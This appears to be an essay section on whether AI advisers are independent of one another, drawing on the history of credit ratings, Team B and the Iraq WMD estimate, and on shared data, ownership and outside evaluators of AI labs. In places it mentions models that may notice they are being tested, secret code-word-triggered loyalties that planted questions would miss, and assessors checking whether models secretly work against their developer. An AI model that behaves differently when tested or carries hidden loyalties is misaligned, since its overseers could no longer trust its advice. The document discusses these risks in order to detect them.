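Before the crisis, regulators and investors often argued that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this on company bonds in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011). Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of the ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its growth varied across industries. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport. This variation let Becker and Milbourn compare how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed in industries where Fitch's share grew more with those where it grew less.

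Where Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and the ratings became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low (25th percentile), companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely as companies with better ratings to default within three years, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high (75th percentile).

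Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened rating agencies' incentive to protect their reputations. An agency that expects large profits for decades has a lot to lose from an inaccurate rating, and a third competitor reduces those profits. They also considered whether Fitch had simply grown in industries where default was hard to predict, but this seems unlikely because companies' accounts predicted default as well in the industries where Fitch grew as elsewhere. Ratings shopping could not explain the result either, since S&P and Moody's rate nearly all American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays.

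The result is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition but controlled differently for unobserved differences between industries. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P's and Moody's ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016 were higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share.

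Fitch's arrival also changed how investors combined the ratings. Lehman Brothers' widely used bond index had classified each bond by the lower of its ratings from Moody's and S&P. From July 2005 it used the middle of the three agencies' ratings, so if Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was junk, Fitch decided. One sceptical agency could previously keep a bond out of the investment-grade index, but now the issuer could overrule that agency by getting a favourable rating from Fitch. An early study found that Fitch's ratings tended to be higher than its rivals', but not especially so at the boundary with junk.

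### An entrant that improved ratings

Insurance is a more encouraging case. For many years, A.M. Best was the main agency rating American insurers' ability to pay claims. S&P then entered the market. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*, found that S&P used a different scale and stricter standards, and targeted insurers that were better than average for their existing grade.

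If A.M. Best gives an A to both a very strong insurer and a barely adequate one, the strong insurer gains by paying for a second, stricter rating that the other could not obtain. The issuer still pays, but a lenient rating would be useless to it because it wants to stand out from weaker rivals. This gave S&P a commercial reason to be strict. A bank selling a CDO in 2006 usually just needed a AAA grade, so it had no reason to choose a stricter agency.

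Going from one agency to two may also add more than going from two to three. Becker and Milbourn point to stock analysts as a market where competition seems to help. Investors who use the analysts' advice pay for it indirectly, and the analysts' short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong, while a bond rating may take ten or twenty years to test.

### The reforms and their results

American reforms largely kept the system in which issuers pay for ratings. In 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission barred agencies from rating products they had helped to design. It also made banks share the data behind their products with other agencies, which could then publish ratings that nobody had paid for. This rule makes an independent opinion possible, but an agency has little reason to do the work for free. The Senate investigators wanted the commission to rank agencies by accuracy. According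 to Insurance Journal (2011), Dodd-Frank did little to change payment by issuers.

The European Union went further in 2013 by requiring issuers of securitised products, such as pools of mortgages, to hire at least two agencies that are independent of each other. They must also consider hiring one with less than 10% of the market, and record their decision if they do not. For repackaged products such as CDOs of mortgage securities, an agency can rate one originator's deals for at most four years and must then wait up to four more years before rating them again. Small agencies are exempt from this rotation rule.

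The two-rating rule would have changed little in 2006, when most CDOs already had two ratings. It ensures a second opinion, but the issuer can still pick the two most generous agencies. It would do more for tranches with a single rating, like those Benmelech and Dlugosz studied. The rotation rule instead aims to keep an agency from growing too close to a regular customer. It has had little chance to work because few banks issued repackaged securities after the crisis, and a 2017 EU law banned most new ones.

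The reforms have not ended the three agencies' dominance either. In 2025, they still earned about 92% of the industry's revenue in the EU. Smaller agencies won business in mortgage securities, but Flynn and Ghent found in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* that entrants into structured products like these gave higher ratings than the older agencies. The older agencies also seemed to become more generous as the entrants gained market share, and gave higher ratings where issuers could shop around. One might have expected them to be more cautious in this period, since their reputations were already poor and they had less to gain from inflated ratings.

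Regulation may have helped somewhat. The study of government ratings found that pressure from regulators weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business. But Gilmore (2025), in *Insurers and private credit*, reports a similar complaint in a new market, that small agencies may be understating the risk of the private loans that insurers now hold.

### How well the comparison fits AI advisers

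A principal usually pays for AI advice directly, which is closer to how stock analysts are paid than to how rating agencies are. This changes when someone else supplies the advice. If a company attaches favourable assessments from three AI models to a permit application, the ministry reviewing it is in the position of an investor reading ratings that the issuer bought.

Having the user pay isn't complete protection either. *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, an article from Competition Policy International, quotes the remark that ratings quality "has surprisingly few friends", because investors who already own a bond don't want it downgraded. A minister who has announced a policy may similarly not want to hear it criticized, and a developer that wants to renew its contract may make its model more agreeable.

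The closest parallel is the choice of which opinions to show. An official who favours a new rail line can ask five models about it, discard the three least favourable answers and give the minister the other two. If the models' errors are independent, the minister's impression will be too favourable by about 0.8 of a typical error, as calculated earlier. Selecting answers is easier with AI than it was with ratings, because each answer costs a few dollars and the official can rerun the same model until it produces a favourable one. Buying access to more developers' models would give the official more answers to choose from.

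The comparison also applies where advisers share data and methods. The agencies had separate owners, staff and reputations, and competed fiercely, yet they missed the same event. Agreement among AI models still has some value on ordinary questions, as Kohli's tests showed, but the mortgage case suggests it is less reliable on unusual ones, such as whether a country could suffer a kind of crisis absent from its recent records.

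Other features of the ratings market have no close equivalent in most AI advice. Banks knew roughly how the agencies' models worked and could design a CDO to just qualify for AAA. Few questions a ministry asks are engineered this way, although a bidder that knows which models will assess its proposal could rewrite it until they all approve. Ratings were also public, and regulations gave them legal force, so one mistake affected thousands of investors at once. Bad advice to a single ministry does less damage, unless many governments rely on the same models.

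A principal can also question an AI adviser more closely than most investors could question Moody's. Before relying on the model, the principal can run it on hundreds of past decisions and ask what would make its answer wrong. An investor in 2006 would have learned more by asking each agency what would happen to a AAA CDO if house prices fell by a fifth nationwide than by collecting a third rating.

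## Rival intelligence analysis: Team B and Iraq's weapons

In 1976 the US government had outside experts assess the same evidence as its own intelligence analysts to see whether they would interpret it differently. In 2002 several separate agencies were each free to object to a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons. Both arrangements produced rival opinions, but neither prevented serious mistakes.

Each case concerned a National Intelligence Estimate, a document in which the American intelligence agencies give their joint judgment on a question. The CIA usually led the drafting, and agencies that disagreed could add a dissent.

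### Who chose Team B

In the 1960s, U.S. estimates of Soviet long-range missiles were repeatedly too low. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by Raymond Garthoff, reports that the 1964 estimate predicted 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1970. The Soviet Union had 1,371 by then. The Air Force usually gave higher figures than the CIA, but its dissent that year predicted only 600 to 900, so a reader who compared the two would still have been badly misled.

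In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of executives, scientists and former officials, proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford. The CIA's director, William Colby, resisted the proposal, but his successor, the future president George Bush, agreed to it in 1976. Three outside panels would study the same secret data as the official analysts. Two covered missile accuracy and air defence, and the third covered Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the third panel, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia.

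Accounts differ on who picked Team B's members, but not on the criterion. In *Team B* (1986), Pipes writes that the CIA ran the search and had approached two other people before him. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) reports that the advisory board took an active part in the selection. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that its members were "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Their task was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates suggested. Pipes recalls that when he asked whether the panel should act as judges or advocates, officials told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the estimate.

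A capable advocate can make a good case for many false claims. A panel chosen and instructed in this way would probably have reached the same conclusion whatever the Soviet Union's aims were, so the conclusion was weak evidence about them. Readers could learn from the particular facts and arguments in the report, but only if they checked them.

### What the panels concluded and what changed

The missile panel argued that Soviet missiles were, or soon could be, more accurate than the estimate indicated. The air-defence panel argued that Soviet defences might do better against low-flying bombers. The Senate committee found these two exchanges the most rewarding, with real give and take. The questions in these exchanges were narrow, and both sides could argue from measurements.

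Pipes's panel argued that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that within ten years they might feel strong enough to challenge the West directly. It blamed the agencies' supposed complacency mainly on "mirror-imaging", which means assuming that an opponent thinks the way one's own side does. Because American officials saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, the panel argued, American analysts assumed Soviet officials did too.

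The debate on objectives was lopsided because the agencies sent fairly junior specialists to face well-known and articulate opponents. This broke one of George's conditions for multiple advocacy, that the advocates have comparable standing. Team B, for its part, had at most twelve weeks to absorb the material and write its report, in which it admitted that this was too little time.

A newspaper reported that Team B's challenge had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees". The Senate committee called that incorrect, and the wording of the estimates supports the committee. In 1974 the CIA doubted that Soviet leaders had firmly decided between accepting parity and seeking clear superiority. In December 1976 it added that they hoped their forces would give them more latitude for a vigorous foreign policy. Garthoff thinks Team B made some of the CIA's statements about objectives more cautious,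 but he attributes the later changes on specific weapons to new evidence. In a memo the CIA has since released, Bush denied that pressure from Team B had shaped the estimate at all.

The agencies moved further apart. The armed services dissented more strongly than before, and the State Department dissented in the opposite direction. In January 1977 a separate estimate set out two rival lines of argument without saying which agencies held which. Bush's *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence* explains that the aim was to help readers understand the argument rather than to resolve it. Leaving out the agencies' names prevented their reputations from swaying readers, but it also meant readers couldn't ask which side had been right in the past.

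### How Team B's claims turned out

| Team B's position in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Perhaps 500 Backfire bombers built by early 1984 | 235 |
| The Soviet Union could convert its SS-20 missiles to intercontinental range | It converted none |
| The civilian economy did not constrain strategic forces and probably wouldn't soon | The CIA found in 1982 that military spending had grown about 2% a year since 1976, with almost no growth in weapons purchases |
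| Civil defence was on course to keep casualties in a nuclear war "acceptable"; the Soviet goal was under 10 million | CIA studies put immediate deaths at 15 million even with full sheltering and evacuation, and 85 million with little preparation |

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the estimate were wrong. He was not a neutral judge, because he had worked on such estimates and later on arms-control talks that the panel's allies opposed. However, the bomber and missile counts do not depend on his opinion.

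Team B's reasoning about submarines shows how it went wrong. Soviet researchers had spent heavily on ways to detect American submarines without using sound. American intelligence had found no working system, and the official estimate judged success unlikely within ten years. Team B called the absence of a system "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviet navy might already have deployed one. By this reasoning, the threat was confirmed whether or not intelligence found a system, but no such threat appeared.

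Team B also promoted the view that the Soviet missile programme aimed at a disarming first strike. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, argues that even a theoretical ability to destroy American missiles would probably have brought no political gain, because the outcome of an attack was so uncertain and the remaining American forces were so strong. According to the History News Network, a later study of Soviet intentions for the Pentagon found that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness, partly because they overlooked how much the arms industry drove the build-up. But it also found that US officials had played down the chance that Moscow would strike first if it expected an attack, so Team B's more sombre reading was closer to the truth on that point.

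### The arguments for and against the exercise

Pipes begins his defence with the agencies' own record. He quotes the advisory board's executive secretary, who recalled that an internal CIA review of ten years of estimates was so damning that Bush had no choice but to accept the experiment. Two senators defended the choice of members in separate statements attached to the 1978 review. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that if the purpose was to learn why past estimates had misled, it made sense to pick people who had disagreed with them. He wrote that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had declined to say which side was right, and argued that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it was accurate.

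The committee's majority accepted the idea of outside review but found that the panel's composition had "predetermined" the outcome. It wanted future panels to represent a broad range of opinion. Gary Hart went further and called the exercise "camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that agencies could already dissent, and thought the experiment had intimidated people with more balanced views.

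Wallop's test is a good one, and Team B does badly on it. But a critic can correctly identify a flaw in a judgment and still propose the wrong replacement. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft review written that February by the intelligence community's own staff, found that the panel's alternative view was "asserted, not documented". Yet it upheld the charge of mirror-imaging on missile forces. Analysts had expected Soviet leaders to be satisfied with rough equality, although Soviet military writings available at the time suggested that they wanted more. The review rejected the same charge on submarine detection and beam weapons, finding that analysts had weighed the evidence. Since the reviewers belonged to the institution under attack, their partial agreement is some evidence that Team B was partly right. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the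 Archives* (2025) still defends Team B's report, mainly for the analytical mistakes it identified.

Timing also weakens Moynihan's argument. The estimates had been too low in the 1960s, but Garthoff reports that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its forces. The panel was therefore pushing the analysts towards an error they were already starting to make. Its members knew about the earlier underestimates, but nobody could yet know that the new estimates were too high. A second outside panel of people who thought the estimates too alarming would have cost little more, and would have shown readers how wide a range of conclusions the same data could support.

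### The dissents in the 2002 estimate

In September 2002, while Congress was debating military action against Iraq, several senators asked for an estimate of its weapons programmes. The intelligence agencies had never produced one devoted to the subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report. They finished the new estimate in under three weeks. It judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, in the view of most agencies, was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

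Three agencies disagreed with parts of it. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) thought Iraq wanted nuclear weapons but saw no compelling evidence of a coherent programme to build them. An important piece of the evidence was that Iraq had been buying high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, whose laboratories employ centrifuge specialists, judged the tubes poorly suited to that, and INR thought they were probably for artillery rockets. Air Force intelligence thought Iraq's new drone was too small to be mainly for spreading chemical or biological agents, and was probably for reconnaissance.

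The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments* (2002), the summary at the front of the estimate, displays the agencies' objections in quite different ways. The last column of the table describes the unclassified version that the CIA published on 4 October.

| Dissent | Place in the classified estimate | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| INR on the nuclear programme | Two paragraphs at the end of the summary, with a pointer in its first paragraph | Only a hint, in the phrase "most analysts" |
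| Energy on the tubes | One sentence in brackets, after the majority's view | "Some" unnamed specialists |
| Air Force on drones | A separate item, after four others about missiles and drones | Omitted |
| INR on uranium from Africa | An annex, on page 84 | Omitted |

The fourth dissent was the hardest to find. On page 24, the estimate reported that Iraq had been "vigorously trying" to buy uranium ore, and described a possible deal with Niger. Sixty pages later, at the end of a passage about aluminium tubes, INR called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious".

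The public version also removed expressions of doubt. The classified summary began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, while the public text, as quoted by Britain's Iraq Inquiry, began "Iraq has continued". The classified summary included the caveat that there was "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile, then estimated its size at 100 to 500 tonnes. The public text kept the estimate but omitted the caveat. An appendix from the Australian Parliament marks all the missing words, and Kerr's *Contrasting Views on Iraq's WMD* sets the public text beside the inspectors' findings. The war had already begun when the White House released the fuller summary, which the National Security Archive (2004), a research institute in Washington, dates to July 2003.

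All three agencies were closer to the truth than the majority. After the invasion, the US sent the Iraq Survey Group to search for the weapons. It found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that the tubes were for rockets. INR was partly wrong, because it still believed Iraq had a limited nuclear effort.

### Who read the dissents

Members of Congress could read the classified estimate before they voted on the war in October 2002, but The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the summary. In his January 2003 State of the Union address, President Bush repeated a British claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. A White House official later said that neither Bush nor his national security adviser had read the whole estimate, so they would not have seen INR's comment on page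 84.

Lack of reading only partly explains why the dissent had so little effect. In 2006 the journalist Murray Waas reported that Bush had received a one-page summary, which included the view of INR and the Energy Department that the tubes were for conventional weapons. The dissent apparently changed nothing, perhaps partly because the page also gave the view of "most agencies". Counting agencies was a poor way to settle a question about centrifuges, because only the Energy Department had much expertise in them.

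The dissents were not fully independent of each other either. INR wrote that it accepted the judgment of the Energy Department's experts on the tubes, though it added its own reasons, such as how little Iraq had done to hide the purchases. Anyone who treated the two agencies' dissents as separate evidence would have counted one technical assessment twice. The agencies also drew different conclusions from that assessment, since the Energy Department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

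### Curveball

No agency dissented from the judgment that Iraq had biological weapons. One of the estimate's most alarming claims was that Iraq had mobile factories for making them, and nearly all the evidence for this came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. The Senate committee's inquiry in 2004 and a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb in 2005 reconstructed what happened.

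German intelligence questioned Curveball and would not let American officers interview him. It passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent about 100 reports to other agencies without checking whether he was reliable. CIA analysts believed him largely because his accounts were detailed and technically plausible. Some CIA officers heard doubts about him from German officials in late 2002, but former officials disagree about how far up those warnings went.

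Each agency could see that the others believed in the mobile factories, but none had evidence of its own. If there is a 40% chance that a source is lying, that chance is still 40% after ten agencies repeat the claim. The Silberman-Robb commission found that daily intelligence briefings for senior officials repeated the same material so often that a few sources looked like many.

Curveball's account appeared to have some corroboration. When Secretary of State Colin Powell described the factories to the United Nations in February 2003, he cited four human sources. The first was Curveball. The fourth was an Iraqi defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had declared a fabricator nine months earlier. The agency had not withdrawn his reports, so analysts kept using them. In 2011 Curveball told the Guardian that he had made up his story.

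INR examined the evidence on Iraq's nuclear programme itself and was more accurate than the CIA, but it accepted the majority's view on biological weapons, even though it had the same staff and the same freedom to dissent. An institution that reaches an independent judgment on one question may have no evidence or analysis of its own on another.

### What changed afterwards

A law passed in December 2004 created a director of national intelligence above the agencies and required a regular process for alternative analysis. Directives issued in 2007 told analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, explain their uncertainty and consider other explanations. Agencies that supply secret sources must now formally assess the strengths and weaknesses of those sources before an estimate relies on them. This rule is aimed at the problem with Curveball, because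 under the old procedure an analyst could reasonably assume that somebody else had checked him.

The effect on presentation is visible in a November 2007 estimate, which stated with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The first paragraph of its public summary also disclosed that the Energy Department and the council that oversees estimates were only moderately confident that the halt covered the whole programme. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran's coordinated effort had ended by the end of 2003 but that some activities had continued, which supports both the main judgment and the reservation.

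One success doesn't show that the reforms made estimates more accurate overall. A 2016 study by the RAND Corporation found that the agencies did not systematically evaluate the structured methods, such as devil's advocacy, that they taught analysts. It would be hard to compare accuracy fairly before and after the reforms, because many estimates are secret and many concern intentions that nobody can verify for decades. There is much stronger evidence that readers now see more of the disagreement than that they make better decisions because of it.

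### What carries over to AI advisers

An official who tells one model to attack a plan is repeating the Team B exercise on a small scale. The model's objections may be valuable, as Team B's point about mirror-imaging was, but they should not count as a vote against the plan, because the model would have opposed any plan it was told to attack. The same is true of a model chosen for its known leanings. A fairer test is to have another model defend the plan and then check which side's factual claims are correct.

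The Curveball problem is likely to be common with AI. Models from five developers may search the web and cite five different articles that all repeat one company's press release. Their agreement would then be about as reliable as the press release alone. A principal can ask each adviser where its most important claims originally came from. In 2002, analysts could not forget Curveball's reports once they had read them, but a ministry using AI can remove one document from the file, put the question to fresh copies of every model and see whether the answer changes. If the conclusion depends on that document, someone should check the document before the minister acts. This test does not work for a falsehood the models learned in training, because removing a document from the file does not remove what they already learned.

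The Energy Department was right in its dissent about centrifuges because it employed people who understood them, and Air Force intelligence was right about drones for much the same reason. General-purpose models from competing developers don't divide expertise this way, and they have learned from much the same text. On a technical question, a specialist with its own data may be worth more than several additional general models, but a majority vote would let the general models overrule it.

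Some of these human problems should be easier to avoid with AI advisers. A model has no career to protect by agreeing with a superior, and if the principal collects each answer separately, the advisers don't have to confront each other as junior analysts had to confront a famous professor. Length is a bigger danger, however. INR's doubt about African uranium was on page 84 of a document that took several agencies weeks to write, and a panel of AI advisers can produce that many pages in a few minutes.

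## What independence between AI advisers requires

The State and Energy Departments filed separate dissents about Iraq's aluminium tubes, but both relied on the same technical assessment. Competing AI developers can be similarly connected through shared data, suppliers, owners and governments. No decision-maker will find leading models without any such links, so it has to work out which links would defeat the purpose of consulting several models.

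### Training data and human raters

Most developers start by training their models on overlapping copies of the public web, and they also buy data from some of the same sellers. Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google in February 2024 and to OpenAI three months later. Developers also pay people to write sample answers and choose the better of two responses. A few companies supply these workers to several rival developers. Surge AI has worked for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and Scale AI worked for OpenAI and Google until Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. If one company's raters prefer confident answers, every model that learns from their choices may sound more confident than it should. No one knows how much of the overlap in models' errors comes from shared raters.

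### Distillation

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can carry one developer's mistakes into a rival's model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access limits and were collecting its models' answers. Musk conceded in court that xAI, an American developer, had also distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026).

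Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, whereas Musk made an awkward admission about his own company. None of these disclosures shows how much the newer models resemble the ones they learned from. But a ministry that adds Moonshot's Kimi to check Claude may be getting some of Claude's opinion twice. Kimi would be a safer choice for a panel without Claude.

### Clouds, chips and owners

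Amazon, Google and Microsoft each develop models, rent computers to rival developers and own shares in some of them. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, but had no voting rights and sold a competing model, Gemini. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. A month later, Microsoft announced an investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic, Nvidia announced one of up to $10 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon. Funding rounds change these stakes, so a principal should check the current figures.

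Someone who consults both ChatGPT and Claude is using products from two developers that share an investor, Microsoft, and a cloud host. The shared host doesn't make their mistakes more alike, though an outage could stop both. The shared investor matters most when the question concerns Microsoft, such as whether to break up its cloud business.

### Governments and common interests

The US government can restrict all American developers, as foreign customers learned in June 2026. The 2018 CLOUD Act also lets it demand data that American companies store abroad.

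Developers also share interests as an industry. They all gain if a ministry decides to automate its tax helpline with AI, whichever company wins the contract. They have also taken the same side in public. In September 2026 the leaders of frontier AI companies called for "pacing the frontier" of AI development, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They may be right, but a government that asked those companies' models about a slowdown should not count the models' agreement as several independent opinions.

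### What the principal gives to every adviser

Tieman and Markou suggest comparing advisers' complete configurations, including their instructions, memory, tools and past interactions, not just their models. If a ministry gives three models the same briefing paper, instructions and search engine, it recreates the Curveball problem, because all three answers depend on the same sources. These shared inputs are also the easiest link between the advisers to remove, since the ministry can change what it sends without anyone's permission.

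The table shows which of the four reasons for consulting several advisers each link undermines.

| Link | Catching errors | Offsetting interests | Preventing capture | Keeping advice available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data or raters | Yes | If the source is slanted | If someone plants material in it | No |
| Distillation | Yes | If slants carry over | If hidden behaviour carries over | No |
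| Cloud or chips | No | On questions about the supplier | If the host can alter the service | Yes |
| Investor | No | On questions about the investor | If the investor has control | If both need its money |
| Government | No | On that government's interests | Yes | Yes |
| Industry interests | No | Yes | No | No |
| Instructions and documents | Yes | If their author has a stake | Yes, by their author | No |

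### Testing for independence

The most relevant test uses the principal's own past decisions. The ministry gives each adviser the file as it stood at the time and compares the answers with what happened. Famous cases, such as Ireland's 2008 bank guarantee, are no use because their outcomes are in every model's training data.

Fifty past cases give only a rough estimate of how correlated the advisers' errors are. If the measured correlation is 0.4, the true one could plausibly be from 0.14 to 0.61, so three advisers could be worth between 1.4 and 2.3 independent ones. With 200 cases, the estimate of their worth narrows to between 1.5 and 1.9.

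For questions with several possible answers, the ministry can borrow Tieman and Markou's method. It asks each adviser five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers for any two advisers on each question. It ignores the pairs in which both answers are right and calculates A, the share of the remaining pairs in which both give the same wrong answer. The overlap beyond chance is

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

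where E is the share expected if the two advisers' errors were unrelated. Suppose each adviser is wrong 20% of the time. Unrelated advisers would both be wrong in 11% of the pairs that contain at least one error. If other models' wrong answers match half the time, E is about 5.6%. A measured share of 24% then gives a κ of 0.20.

Planted questions with known answers can reveal a bias that every adviser shares. For example, the ministry could ask for advice on an old software purchase that it knows went badly, and see whether every model recommends it. Finding a rare fault takes many questions. If a fault affects one relevant answer in a hundred, 50 planted questions have a 39% chance of exposing it, and about 300 have a 95% chance. They would probably all miss a secret loyalty that is triggered only by a code word. Planted questions should also look like ordinary work, because models can sometimes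 tell that someone is testing them, a problem that Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists among the limits of outside tests.

A contract can require each vendor to disclose the developer's major shareholders, cloud hosts and rater companies, as well as any other models whose outputs it used in training. But developers have reason to hide the most important links. Musk, for example, made his admission only when OpenAI's lawyers questioned him. The text-compression test described earlier could help the ministry decide which denials to question. In that study, similar writing and shared mistakes were most strongly linked on two of the hardest exams, with correlations of −0.45 and −0.34.

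### Outside inspection of developers

A customer sees only a model's answers. Forethought recommends that auditors look for secret loyalties by examining the models, their training data and the code that trained them. Only a developer can give auditors that access.

In October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving internal access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees got company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the models' architecture, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (Akinai, 2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in agreed categories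 and has the final say on what falls into those categories. METR may tell readers how much access it had.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was still free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), had also agreed that risk was low in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to do great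 harm, and they did not credit Anthropic's safeguards with keeping the risk low. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but didn't.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. These are good reasons not to treat METR like a bank regulator. But METR has published conclusions that Anthropic probably did not want published, which is some evidence of independence.

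Who should pay evaluators is also unsettled. Anthropic eventually wants a pooled fund or governments to pay them. For now, according to Akinai, it pays the consultancy Accenture directly for similar work and is discussing with nonprofits how they could use their own money. Direct payment by the company being assessed caused trouble at the rating agencies. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal on government support by December 15, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

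OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on that announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the extracts in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
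|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months; to publish what employees say, it needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own proof |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reward-based training | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks; it can publish nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
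| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce warns that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access.

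These inspections mostly concern models that deceive people or escape control, so a finance ministry can't use them to find out whether a model favours its developer's investors. METR also works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if its methods miss a fault in one company's models, they may miss it in the other's. A government could ask inspectors to check something narrower and directly relevant to advice, such as whether a developer trained its model on a rival's outputs.

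### A bank guarantee, from Friday to Sunday

Suppose a finance ministry learns on a Friday evening that a bank may fail on Monday. It can guarantee all the bank's debts, or close the bank over the weekend and pay the insured depositors. Closing the bank would cost the country €2 billion. A guarantee would cost nothing if the bank is sound and only short of cash, because depositors would stop withdrawing their money. If the bank is insolvent (its losses exceed its capital), the guarantee would cost €6 billion. The guarantee therefore has the lower expected cost if the probability of insolvency is below one third. Nobody has tested the whole procedure that follows, although there is evidence for most of its parts.

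The ministry should choose its advisers months before it needs them, when it has time to test them on old cases. News that it is discussing a guarantee could start a run on the bank, so it self-hosts three open-weight models: Mistral's, Moonshot's Kimi and Amazon's Ergo. They come from three countries, and the panel leaves out Claude because some of Kimi's training is suspected to have come from it. On Friday the ministry checks for conflicts of interest. If the bank has lent heavily to builders of data centres, Amazon may gain from a rescue, and the ministry should replace Ergo with another model.

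Before seeing any AI answer, the official in charge reads the file, estimates the risk of insolvency at 25%, and writes this down. The official leaves the estimate out of the prompts to the models because, in the trial with doctors, the AI tended to repeat diagnoses it had already been shown. The written estimate also preserves a judgment whose mistakes may differ from the models'.

Someone with no stake in the outcome writes the question. "How likely is it that the bank is insolvent, and what are the options?" is better than "Should we rescue the bank?" because it doesn't suggest an answer and leaves room for options the ministry has missed. Each adviser answers five times, because models in the nuclear tests often changed their advice between runs. The options appear in a different order each time, and the ministry uses each adviser's median estimate.

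**Searching separately.** All three advisers receive the bank supervisor's data. Each then searches the ministry's archive separately and lists the original source of each main claim. The ministry also repeats the exercise without the bank's presentation, because the bank wants the guarantee and all three advisers might rely on what it says.

A records officer outside the team stores every answer, including any reruns, before anybody reads them. This prevents officials from picking the answer they like and discarding the others, much as banks shopped for favorable credit ratings. The advisers don't see one another's answers, because debate made shared wrong answers more common in the Llama experiment.

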